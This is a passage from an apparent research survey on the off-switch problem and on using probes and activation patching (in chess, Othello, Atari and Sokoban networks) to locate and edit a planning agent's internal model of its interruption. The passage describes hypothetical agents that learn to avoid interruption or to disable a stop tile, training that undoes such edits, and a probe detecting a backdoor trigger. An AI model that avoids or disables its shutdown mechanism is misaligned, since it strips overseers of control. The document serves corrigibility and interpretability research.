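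Some researchers treat preserving the switch as part of the problem, while others set it aside. Arbital's *Utility indifference* defines the term to include wanting to keep the switch, but the formula above doesn't make an agent want this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* leaves out repair and preservation. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds a separate objective, ranked above the agent's task, to leave the predicted chance of a successful shutdown unchanged. An agent needs an accurate model of its off-switch to pursue that objective, and edit A would make the model inaccurate. Combining the two would therefore require one model for planning the task and another for protecting the switch. Holtman regards the related problem of stopping every machine that an agent might build as unsolved.

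Finally, further training could reverse the edit. An agent with edit A goes back to stepping on the tile, which stops it half the time. Even one interruption in 23 passes would suggest a probability above the 4.2% at which the button becomes worth pressing. Hiding the button from the agent's sensors wouldn't reliably prevent this, because the agent may infer from other observations that the button exists, as Riedl and Harrison note.

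Holtman's agent also keeps learning by rebuilding L from its growing record. But the record contains the actions the agent executed, and the mode isn't part of the environment that L predicts. After a stop, the record shows only that the agent did nothing. Overrides give Q-learning the same protection. If the training program records the actions the agent chose rather than those it executed, a researcher would have to freeze the model after the edit or repeat the edit after each update.

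### Finding the stop variable in a learned model

Holtman can leave the stop mode out of the planning world because the designer defined it as a separate variable from the start. The general method is to draw the planning world as a diagram, find every path to value that runs through the unwanted variable, and delete or redirect the arrows. In Leike and colleagues' description of the warehouse, the interruption is part of the environment, so an accurate L would contain it. If L is a neural network, nobody has labelled that variable or drawn the arrows.

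Holtman writes that an agent that observes the world through sensors may represent it in a format that looks little like the world itself. The design requires only that one can extract predicted sensor readings from the model's states, and that these match the readings the agent's actions would really produce. The planning world may otherwise be "almost a black box" to its designer. MuZero's internal states nearly fit this description, because training ties them only to rewards, values and policies. DreamerV3's decoder also produces predicted images, but an image of an agent standing still doesn't show which activations are keeping it there.

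A *white-box* model is the other extreme. It could be a list of physical objects with their positions and movements, which a designer could edit directly. Holtman suggests adding an imaginary barrier around the agent's computer to discourage the agent from going near it. The designer could do the same for an off-switch, but only if they knew which entries in the list represented it.

Even recording the stop as an override might not keep it out of a black-box model. Holtman points out that a model could learn to predict the robot's movements from the workings of its computer and ignore the action the planner is simulating. If those workings included the stop mechanism, the model would predict that the robot stays still after a button press even when the planner simulates "left". Random exploration and a preference for simple models usually prevent this kind of error, but a stopped agent only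 stands still, so its record contains no evidence about what "left" would do in that state.

To make edit A, the researcher would need to use interpretability to find which activations represent the agent as stuck, or likely to get stuck, in the states it simulates, and which later computations use those activations to predict movement and value. If the edit is correct, the simulated agent should walk off the tile, and the predicted value on the tile should rise from −24.5 to 47. The predictions for walls, lava and the goal should stay the same.

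## Probing: what can be read from game-playing networks and world models

Probes are the usual first step in looking for the activations that represent an interruption. Researchers have used them on networks that play chess, Hex and Othello, and on world models that simulate Atari games, but apparently not yet to study a planner's model of its off-switch.

### A linear probe and its controls

A linear probe turns a weighted sum of one layer's activations into a probability. The researcher tests it on states left out of training. The original warehouse produces only a few dozen different pictures, so nearly all of them would appear in the probe's training data. Leaving whole floor plans out of training avoids this overlap.

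A probe can score well on test data without using anything the network learned. Training the same probe on the raw observation shows how well it can do from the input alone. Training it on the activations of an untrained network with the same architecture shows how much information survives in random combinations of the input. Shuffling the labels shows how well the probe can do by fitting noise. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), for instance, scales every probe's error so that 100% is the error with shuffled labels.

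Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, combines such comparisons into one number:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

The floor is the best score possible from a simple description of the input, and the ceiling is the best possible from the full input. Garg calls the gap between them the *headroom*. For the state of the interruption tile, which the picture shows, the floor and ceiling are both 100%, so there is no headroom.

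Accuracy is also misleading for rare events. Suppose the agent is stuck in 10 of 1,000 recorded states. A probe that always answers "free" is right 99% of the time. The F1 score of a class avoids this by ignoring the cases that the probe correctly assigns to other classes:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where TP counts correct detections, FP false alarms and FN misses. *Macro F1* averages this score over the classes, giving each the same weight. The probe that always answers "free" scores 0.995 on free states and 0 on stuck ones, so its macro F1 is about 0.50. A probe that finds 8 of the 10 stuck states with 4 false alarms has an accuracy of 99.4%, barely higher, but a macro F1 of 0.86.

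### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, which had learned only from playing against itself. They used a program to label positions from 100,000 human games. The labels ranged from whether a player still has both bishops to the overall evaluation by Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. For each of the network's 20 layers, and at many points during training, they fitted linear probes to as many as 100,000 positions. Each layer has 16,384 activations, so they penalised large weights to make each probe rely on only a few of them. For yes-or-no concepts they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which is another way to handle rare events. Their controls were probes on the network's input and probes for random targets.

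A probe could predict Stockfish's evaluation with an R² above 0.75 from the tenth layer on, in networks trained for at least 64,000 steps. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. A control probe could read a simpler concept, piece counts, from the input itself, so finding piece counts in the network meant little.

The concept closest to an interruption was whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. Probes detected it more accurately in later layers, so McGrath and colleagues infer that the network looks at least one move ahead. That is plausible, but a network could also recognise typical mating patterns without looking ahead.

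Probe accuracy for the overall level of threats and the balance of material peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. The later layers may discard this information or encode it in a way that a linear probe misses. A search for an off-switch representation should therefore cover every layer.

The probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's evaluation included 12 positions that it rated better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search will find them, but AlphaZero's network has to anticipate them. The probe had apparently picked up the network's own assessment rather than Stockfish's.

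### The board inside Othello networks

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) studied a network trained on the game Othello that, unlike the chess network, never receives the board as input. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must enclose a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The paper trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

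Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, only slightly better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong on the trained network and about 25% wrong on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board nonlinearly.

The problem was the labels, which marked each disc as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for the black-and-white labels. Garg later calculated that someone who knew who had placed each disc but ignored all later colour changes would get 80% of squares right with the black-and-white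 labels. The linear probe scored 74%, below that baseline. With the relative labels, the baseline is 81%, and the linear probe closes 92% of the gap between it and perfect accuracy.

Both groups then tested whether the network uses this board. Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe's output showed a change to one square, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can produce. Nanda and colleagues only had to add the linear probe's direction to the activations to get 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72. These results are much stronger evidence than a probe score, because the edits changed the network's predictions to match the legal moves on the edited board.

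*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) checked whether the network keeps spare copies of the board, which could undo an edit to one of them. It removed a probe's directions from the activations after layer 5 and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than chance. So that layer had no second linear copy, though the test doesn't rule out nonlinear copies or copies elsewhere.

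Later work has found limits to these edits. Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* describes an edit to one corner disc that also flipped its diagonal neighbour in the network's internal board, because the probe's directions for the two squares overlapped. The network then assigned a low probability to a legal move. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the network often settles on the legal moves in a layer before the full board becomes readable, so it may have ways of finding them that don't depend on the full board. Editing the board still worked in those positions, with 0.112 errors on average.

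In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained the same kind of network on simplified versions of Othello. In one version discs never change colour, in another a player may place a disc next to any of their own, and a third combines both changes. Probes could read the board well in every version, but each simplification made edits less effective, even in the version where the legal moves still depend on the whole board. The researchers suggest that a network compresses the history of a game into a board only when training it to predict the next move favours doing so. The warehouse is simpler than any of these games, so the state of its tile could be perfectly readable and still hard to edit.

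In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) report almost no errors for edits in standard Othello, even when they changed several squares at once. They edited every layer and searched over ten edit strengths for each change in each test position.

### Two world models of Atari games

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applied the same methods to two world models that simulate a game for an agent to learn in. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols and predicts the next ones with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates the next frame by removing noise from an image. The study used 10,000 frames each from Breakout and Pong and took the true positions from the console's memory. The table gives the R² of the best layer for Breakout. The nonlinear probes are small neural networks.

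| | Raw pixels | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are not evidence about the world models, because the same probe does as well on raw pixels. The results for the ball are more interesting, but the control is weak. Its R² for the ball is negative, which is worse than always guessing the average, even though the ball is visible in the picture. Probes on an untrained model scored below −1 on everything, including the score display. These control probes probably overfitted their training data, which would make the trained models look better by comparison. Garg advises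 against calculating headroom when the floor is this far below zero.

Linear probes did nearly as well as nonlinear ones at the best layers, and Zhang concludes that the models represent the game in an approximately linear way. But in one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27 and the nonlinear probe 0.91. In IRIS, probes of the component that compresses single frames already reached an R² of 0.83, and probes of the transformer that predicts what happens next reached only 0.85. So these probes mostly measure how the model encodes a picture rather than how it predicts the ball's motion.

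Zhang tested whether IRIS uses the information by shifting a middle layer's activations along each probe's direction with increasing strength α. Larger shifts changed the predictions more (correlations of at least 0.96). At α = 40, shifting along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as shifting along the ball's. This is weaker evidence that the model uses these representations than the study claims, because pushing activations further in almost any direction that affects the output would also change the predictions more, and the study includes no comparison with random directions. It also measured how much the predictions changed, but not whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place.

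*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a better standard. An edit to a world model should start the intended sequence of predictions, and its effect should differ from the effects of no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target. In the warehouse, a large change in the simulation would not be enough if it wasn't the intended one.

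### Probing the warehouse agent

Suppose that every training warehouse contains both an active tile and a working button, or neither. For each recorded state i, with activations h_i, let T_i be 1 if there is an active tile and B_i be 1 if there is a working button. Then T_i = B_i in every state, and for any probe f and any measure of error ℓ,

$$\sum_i \ell\big(f(h_i), T_i\big) = \sum_i \ell\big(f(h_i), B_i\big).$$

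Training a probe for the tile is therefore the same problem as training one for the button, and it has the same solution. The two probes will also get the same score on any test from these warehouses. More data from these warehouses or a more powerful probe wouldn't help distinguish the tile from the button.

The button's position and its effect are inseparable for the same reason. If every button works, "the button is in this cell" and "stepping on this cell would disable the tile" are true in the same states, at least until the agent presses the button.

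Baldwin found a similar problem with Othello players who favoured one corner of the board. A probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy, but another probe reached 93% on a network that had never trained on such players, because a player's discs accumulate in the favoured corner. Steering along the probe's direction disrupted the network's representation of the board and never fully reversed the preference.

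To separate the tile, the button and the button's effect, the researcher needs layouts in which they don't occur together:

| Layout | Button visible | Tile active | Agent can disable the tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working button | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dead button | Yes | Yes | No |
| Button but no tile | Yes | No | No |
| Lever instead of a button | No | Yes | Yes |

If all four layouts are equally common, a probe that detects only whether the button and the tile are present can predict the last column correctly at most 75% of the time, because it can't distinguish the first two layouts. The layouts should otherwise look alike. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used a similar control in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, where they probed an AlphaZero agent for patterns of pieces in the board game Hex. Their boards without a pattern matched the statistics of the boards that had it,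 but with the relevant pieces moved to random places. They also tested whether the agent could use each pattern to win.

A probe could still succeed just by detecting the cut wire that marks a dead button, because the wire is visible in the picture. To rule this out, the researcher could train the probe on layouts with cut wires and test it on layouts where a red lamp marks a dead button instead. A probe on raw pixels would have learned nothing about lamps, so it would score at most 75%. Against a 75% baseline, a probe on the agent's activations that scored 95% would close (95 − 75) / (100 − 75) = 80% of the gap to a perfect score. Garg reports a comparable result for language models. Probes trained to detect whether number comparisons are true reached 97% when judging whether Spanish–English translations were correct, while a classifier that used only the wording was at chance.

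A planner with a learned world model allows a more direct test. The researcher trains a probe on real states to read whether the tile is active, then applies it to the state the model predicts after a simulated step onto the button. If the agent has a mechanism model, the reading should change to "inactive" for a working button and stay "active" for a dead one. The test requires no label for the button's effect. The main risk is that a probe trained on real states fails on simulated ones, so the researcher should first check it on simulated steps that don't involve the button.

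Work on rules rather than positions is limited. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained probes on an Othello network's activations to detect illegal moves. The probes also distinguished between moves that were illegal because the square was occupied, because they enclosed no discs, or because it was the other player's turn. The researchers leave open whether changing these activations would change the network's moves.

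### What a successful or failed probe proves

Decoding a fact with a probe isn't enough to show that the network represents it. McGrath and colleagues note that a network can't add information to its input, only preserve it, lose it or make it easier to read. If a layer loses nothing, a sufficiently powerful probe could decode anything the input implies, whether or not it matters to the agent. A linear probe that clearly beats its controls supports a narrower claim, that training made the fact easy to read at that layer. Such a result meets Harding's criterion of information but not the criterion of use.

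Othello shows how large the gap can be between what a probe can decode and what a network uses. Nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues' network, which was trained on championship games, read the board with more than 90% accuracy. Yet Cao and colleagues cite a finding that a network trained on such games can predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly suggests that many of the features a probe relies on most don't drive the model's behaviour.

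A failed probe proves even less. The linear Othello probes failed because the researchers had chosen the wrong labels, and the linear probe in DIAMOND's later layer failed because the layer encoded the information nonlinearly. McGrath and colleagues note that their penalty on weights could hide a concept that the network spreads over many squares. In the warehouse, a probe for "the agent is stuck" might fail because the network represents something slightly different, such as "the next move will have no effect". Before concluding that an agent has no model of its off-switch, a researcher would have to try other labels, layers and types of probe, and even then the conclusion would be tentative.

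Barez and colleagues reach a similar verdict in their November 2026 survey, recommending probes mainly as a source of hypotheses. They accept probes as evidence that information is present and as a way to compare layers. They consider it inappropriate to claim from a probe that a model uses the information, or to conclude from a poor probe score that the model lacks a property. They also warn against judging a model's safety by probe results.

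They do endorse probes as detectors. In one case they describe, researchers had given a language model a hidden harmful behaviour set off by a trigger. A linear probe ranked inputs with the trigger above ordinary inputs more than 99% of the time, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. In the warehouse, a probe could likewise warn a supervisor that the agent was about to head for the button, even if the activations the probe read had no influence on the agent's plan.

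## Activation patching: tracing look-ahead in a chess network

A probe can detect when an agent is about to head for the button, but it does not show which activations cause the agent to go there. Activation patching can test this. Its best-known use on a network that appears to plan is a series of experiments on the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, or Leela.

### How a patching experiment works

The researcher picks two inputs, one *clean* and one *corrupted*, that differ in one detail. They save the activations from the corrupted run and copy them into the clean run, one place at a time. If the output changes, that place carried information about the detail, and the output depended on that information.

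In chess, the usual measure is the change in the *log odds* of the best move, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a move with probability p. On this scale, a fall from 99% to 95% is about as large as one from 50% to 16%.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that patching corrupted activations into a clean run shows which ones are necessary for a behaviour, while patching clean activations into a corrupted run shows which ones are enough to restore it. Suppose the warehouse agent goes to the button only if one component registers an active tile and another registers a working button. Corrupting either component stops the behaviour, but when both are corrupted, restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If instead two components both register that the button works, and either is enough, corrupting one changes nothing. Since nobody knows in advance which arrangement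 a network uses, it makes sense to patch in both directions.

### Future moves in Leela's network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network without its usual tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and 24 *attention heads* in each layer copy information between squares. A move's score depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and at its *target square*, where it lands. The researchers guessed that the network might also store later moves in the activations of the squares those moves involve.

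The researchers needed positions in which looking ahead matters. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move, and discarded those in which a tiny network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. Of the rest, they kept about 22,500 in which Leela gave each of those moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. Counting each player's turn as one move, the rook makes the third move, and h4 is its target square.

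For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred corrupted boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept the boards that lowered Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly lowered the tiny network's. From these it picked the board that changed the tiny network's choices least, so the corruption tends to matter for reasons that a weak player would miss.

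In the early layers, patching the altered square had the largest effect, since it was the only difference between the inputs. In the last layers, the first move's target square mattered most, because the network's output is computed from there. In the middle layers, the third move's target square stood out. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares averaged 0.55.

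Attention head L12H12, in layer 12, appears to carry this information back to the first move. The head has a weight for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares. When the researchers zeroed only the weight linking the third move's target to the first move's target, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

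Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between. The researchers counted 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They took only the heads for the piece that would land on the third move's target square, and blocked the information those heads carry out of that square. In 60% of the puzzles that continue beyond the third move, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. The network therefore seems to use these heads to compute what the piece could do after it arrives. A probe modelled on L12H12 identified the third move's target square 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

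This is good evidence that the network uses information about future moves, but the puzzles are unusual. In 83% of them, the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects are weaker in the other 17%, where the single weight in L12H12 matters less than the other 4,095 combined. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle, whereas the warehouse agent would have to compare at least two routes, the corridor and the detour.

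### How far and how flexibly the network looks ahead

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) looked for such comparisons in the same network. In 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. We would expect this if the network judges a first move partly by what it leads to. To run the same test in the warehouse, researchers would disrupt information about the interruption and check whether the agent becomes more likely to enter the corridor.

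The look-ahead extends beyond the third move but weakens. Probes predicted the fifth move less accurately than the third, and the seventh only somewhat more accurately than probes on an untrained network did. Patching the fifth move's target square had a strong effect in some types of puzzle and almost none in others.

Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved to a different square. This held whether the pattern began at the first move or a later one, so the network seems to reuse the mechanism at different distances. L12H12 also mattered more when checkmate followed, while another head, L12H17, was more active in longer puzzles without checkmate. An off-switch representation found in one warehouse layout might likewise matter little in another.

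The opponent's moves are the closest thing in chess to an interruption by an outside party. Probes could decode these moves, but patching their target squares had little effect unless the player also used those squares. Jenner and colleagues suggest one reason is that the player's first move looks no worse when the network no longer represents the opponent's best reply. In the warehouse, the corridor would look better if the agent no longer represented the interruption, so patching should visibly change which route it chooses.

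Cruz could not determine whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns. The same uncertainty would apply to any off-switch representation found this way.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit closer to the kind the warehouse needs. The researchers split the activity of a newer Leela network into many *features*, patterns that are each active on only a few squares. In one position, White's queen can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. One feature marks squares defended by the opponent's rook. When the researchers copied its activation onto h7, which the rook did not defend, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%. Unlike this edit, which added a nonexistent defender, the warehouse edit would remove a real interruption from the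 agent's internal model.

In the same position, switching off the feature that detects White's pawn on g2 raised the probability of checkmate to 90.6%, although the pawn plays no part in the checkmate. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network had given too much weight to defence.

### Correct moves that later layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a similar problem in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They read a move from each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the move read from an intermediate layer was the winning one but the final output was a different move, and they call these *forgotten puzzles*.

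The intermediate layers might have found the right moves without looking ahead, since a layer that favours checks and captures will pick many winning sacrifices. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, as did the single weight in L12H12. A probe identified the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the override happened in the processing that follows it.

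Most of the forgotten solutions involved sacrifices, which the network usually replaced with quiet moves. Its late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats. When the researchers steered layer 13 to give less weight to those threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On another, more general set of puzzles, the network with the same steering solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before. It also solved about a third of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved before. So the steering does more than uncover answers the network had already computed, and it probably makes the network bolder in general.

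The training target does not explain the error. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's own training search on the forgotten puzzles, and it put 93.1% of its visits on the winning move. (With enough search, the full engine also recovers many of these moves when it plays.)

A mechanism that a researcher has located therefore may not determine the action. For example, the warehouse agent's middle layers might compute whether the corridor is safe, and its last layer might add a learned preference for the button. Edit A, which sets the modelled chance of interruption to zero, could then change the middle layers as intended, but the agent would still go to the button. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the edit was in the wrong place.

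The opposite mistake, wrongly concluding that the agent is indifferent to interruption, is more dangerous. A preference for short routes in the network's later layers could outweigh an intact model of the interruption. The agent would then walk down the corridor and look indifferent until a new layout or further training weakened that preference. Reading a preferred move from every layer before and after an edit would help distinguish these cases.

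### What can mislead a patching experiment

Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" in a sentence locates the parts of a language model that handle the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian locates the parts that handle the language. So patching between two warehouses that differ only in the tile's position would not show how the agent represents what the button does.

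Patching results also depend on how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, corrupted factual prompts either by adding random noise to the key words or by swapping in similar words. With noise, a group of layers around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL seemed central to recalling facts, but this effect was barely visible with swapped words. They suspect that noise puts the model in states it never normally enters, and recommend realistic matched inputs. Jenner and colleagues' corrupted boards largely meet this standard because they are legal chess positions.

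Even when both inputs are realistic, patching may create a combination of activations that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with activations that fill a circle of radius r. Taking one coordinate from one point and the other from a second point can give a result r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. They consider this harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but not if it activates a normally inactive pathway.

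Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that a patch can appear to succeed by activating a normally silent pathway. Their toy network has three hidden units, which hold (x, 0, x) for an input x. The output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output is x and only the third unit contributes to it. Suppose we patch a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has the expected effect without changing the unit that normally determines the output. Edits to a network's weights can work the same way, which may explain why researchers have been able to change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it. An edit could likewise stop the warehouse agent's button presses while leaving its model of the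 interruption intact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They show that the third unit, which does carry the signal, would also fail the test used by Makelov and colleagues. They also consider the evidence from real language models weak, because in one of the two tasks the patches produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time. Whatever one calls the effect, a direction chosen because patching it gives the desired behaviour needs separate evidence that the network uses it on ordinary inputs. Jenner and colleagues avoided this problem by patching whole squares, although replacing one square's activations with those from another run may still create an unnatural combination.

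When a component is disabled, others can compensate and hide its importance. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer's effect increased. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, where three heads help supply the right name in a sentence. The model's margin in favour of that name is normally 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Gong and colleagues find such backups by measuring how much each remaining head's importance grows after they remove the main heads.

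Researchers disagree about why this happens. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes the process as imperfect and noisy. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it follows a simple rule and that nothing switches on. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, and weakened the main signal by degrees. For 68 of the 81 downstream components they tested, the contribution to the verdict changed along a straight line:

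$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 when the researchers remove it and −1 when they reverse it. The slope γ was negative for 52 of these components. Many of them already counteracted the signal in the unmodified model, and they counteracted it less as it shrank. If the same rule held in a planner, a researcher could use a small edit to estimate how strongly other components would counteract the full edit.

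### A matching pair for the warehouse

To test whether the agent models what the button does, the researcher can compare two boards of a kind the agent encountered in training. The boards are identical except that the wire from the button to the tile is intact on one and visibly cut on the other.

Cutting the wire lowers the value of the detour from 37 to −31.5, only 3 points below the direct route, so the agent might not have a clear preference. We can add a safe route that takes 50 steps and is therefore worth 0. The agent should then go to the button when the wire is intact and take the long route when it is cut. The measure is the log odds of moving towards the button rather than along the long route.

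The researcher copies activations from the cut-wire board into the intact one, one cell and layer at a time. In early layers, patching the cell with the gap will affect the agent's choice, as patching the altered square did in Leela. An effect at the button or the tile in later layers would be more informative, but it would not yet show that the agent has a mechanism model. The cut wire changes both whether the button works and how much the detour is worth, and patching a component that encodes either fact could change the agent's choice.

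Two more boards can separate these facts. On the first, the wire is intact but the agent loses 68.5 points on the way to the button, so the detour is again worth −31.5. On the second, the button *activates* a dormant interruption tile and lies on the shortest route. If the wire is intact, stepping on the button would lower the route's value to −28.5, so the agent should take two extra steps to walk around it and earn 41. If the wire is cut, the agent should walk straight over the button and earn 43.

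| Activations copied | If they carry whether the button works | If they carry the value of going to the button |
|---|---|---|
| From cut wire to intact wire | Agent avoids the button | Agent avoids the button |
| From toll to no toll | No change | Agent avoids the button |
| From cut wire to the activating button | Agent walks over the button | Agent still walks around it |

The left-hand pattern would be strong evidence for a mechanism model, because the same activations make the agent avoid one button and step on the other. If every effective patch gave the right-hand pattern, the experiment would show only a difference in value. As with the probes, repeating the first swap with a red lamp in place of the gap would rule out a component that merely detects cut wires.

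If no single patch changes the agent's route, the network may still contain a mechanism model. The network may store several copies of it, as the grid-walking language model apparently did, or a preference in the later layers may override the result. The researcher could then patch several layers at once and check whether the move read from the middle layers changes, even if the final choice doesn't.

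## Reading and rewriting plans in a Sokoban-playing network

The patching experiments on Leela located information about future moves but did not explain how the network computes those moves. Researchers have explained more of a much smaller network that plays Sokoban. They can read its plan from its activations, rewrite it, and trace much of the planning to particular weights. It is the most fully explained learned planner so far, and its world of walls and corridors closely resembles the warehouse.

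### The game and the network

A Sokoban player walks around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can push a box but not pull it, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In the version Bush and colleagues used, the grid is 8 by 8 squares. The player loses 0.01 points per step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

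The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its core has three layers. Each layer stores two similar sets of 32 numbers for every square of the board and carries them from one step to the next. To update a square, a layer mainly uses the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*. It then outputs a policy and a value estimate.

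The network learned from reward alone, without being trained to predict the next state of the board, and it has no external search program. After 250 million training steps, Bush and colleagues' version solved 97.3% of levels it had not been trained on.

### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network plans square by square. They gave every square two labels, one for the direction in which the agent will next step onto it and one for the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after each episode.

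For each label they trained a linear probe on only the network's 32 activations at the square in question. In the second layer, the probes' F1 scores for the four box directions were between 0.91 and 0.93. A probe on the raw observation of the same square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. This baseline is weak because a single square reveals little about the future, but adding the eight neighbouring squares raised it only to about 0.4 and barely changed the score on the network's activations. So the network apparently stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

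The researchers also tested the alternative hypothesis that the network stores a list of its next ten actions. Probes for that list did only slightly better on the network's activations than on the raw observation, even with a whole layer as input. The plan seems to represent routes but not when each move will happen.

The plan also improves when the network gets extra computation before the agent moves. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later behavior more accurately. In another test, the agent starts beside a box at the mouth of a corridor that has another box inside. Pushing the first box onto the nearest target seals the corridor. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but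 needed three steps of standing still to reach that rate when it was 14 squares long. We would expect this if the network extends a route a few squares at a time and detects the conflict only when the route reaches the entrance.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a similar plan in a DRC they had trained for 2 billion steps. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. The agent often walks in a circle before touching any box, although it loses points for every step. Giving it six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles, so it probably circles to gain computing time.

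### Rewriting the plan

To test whether the network uses this plan, Bush and colleagues added a probe's own weights to the activations. If $w_k$ is the probe's weight vector for label k and $g_{x,y}$ holds the 32 numbers at square (x, y), the edit is

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

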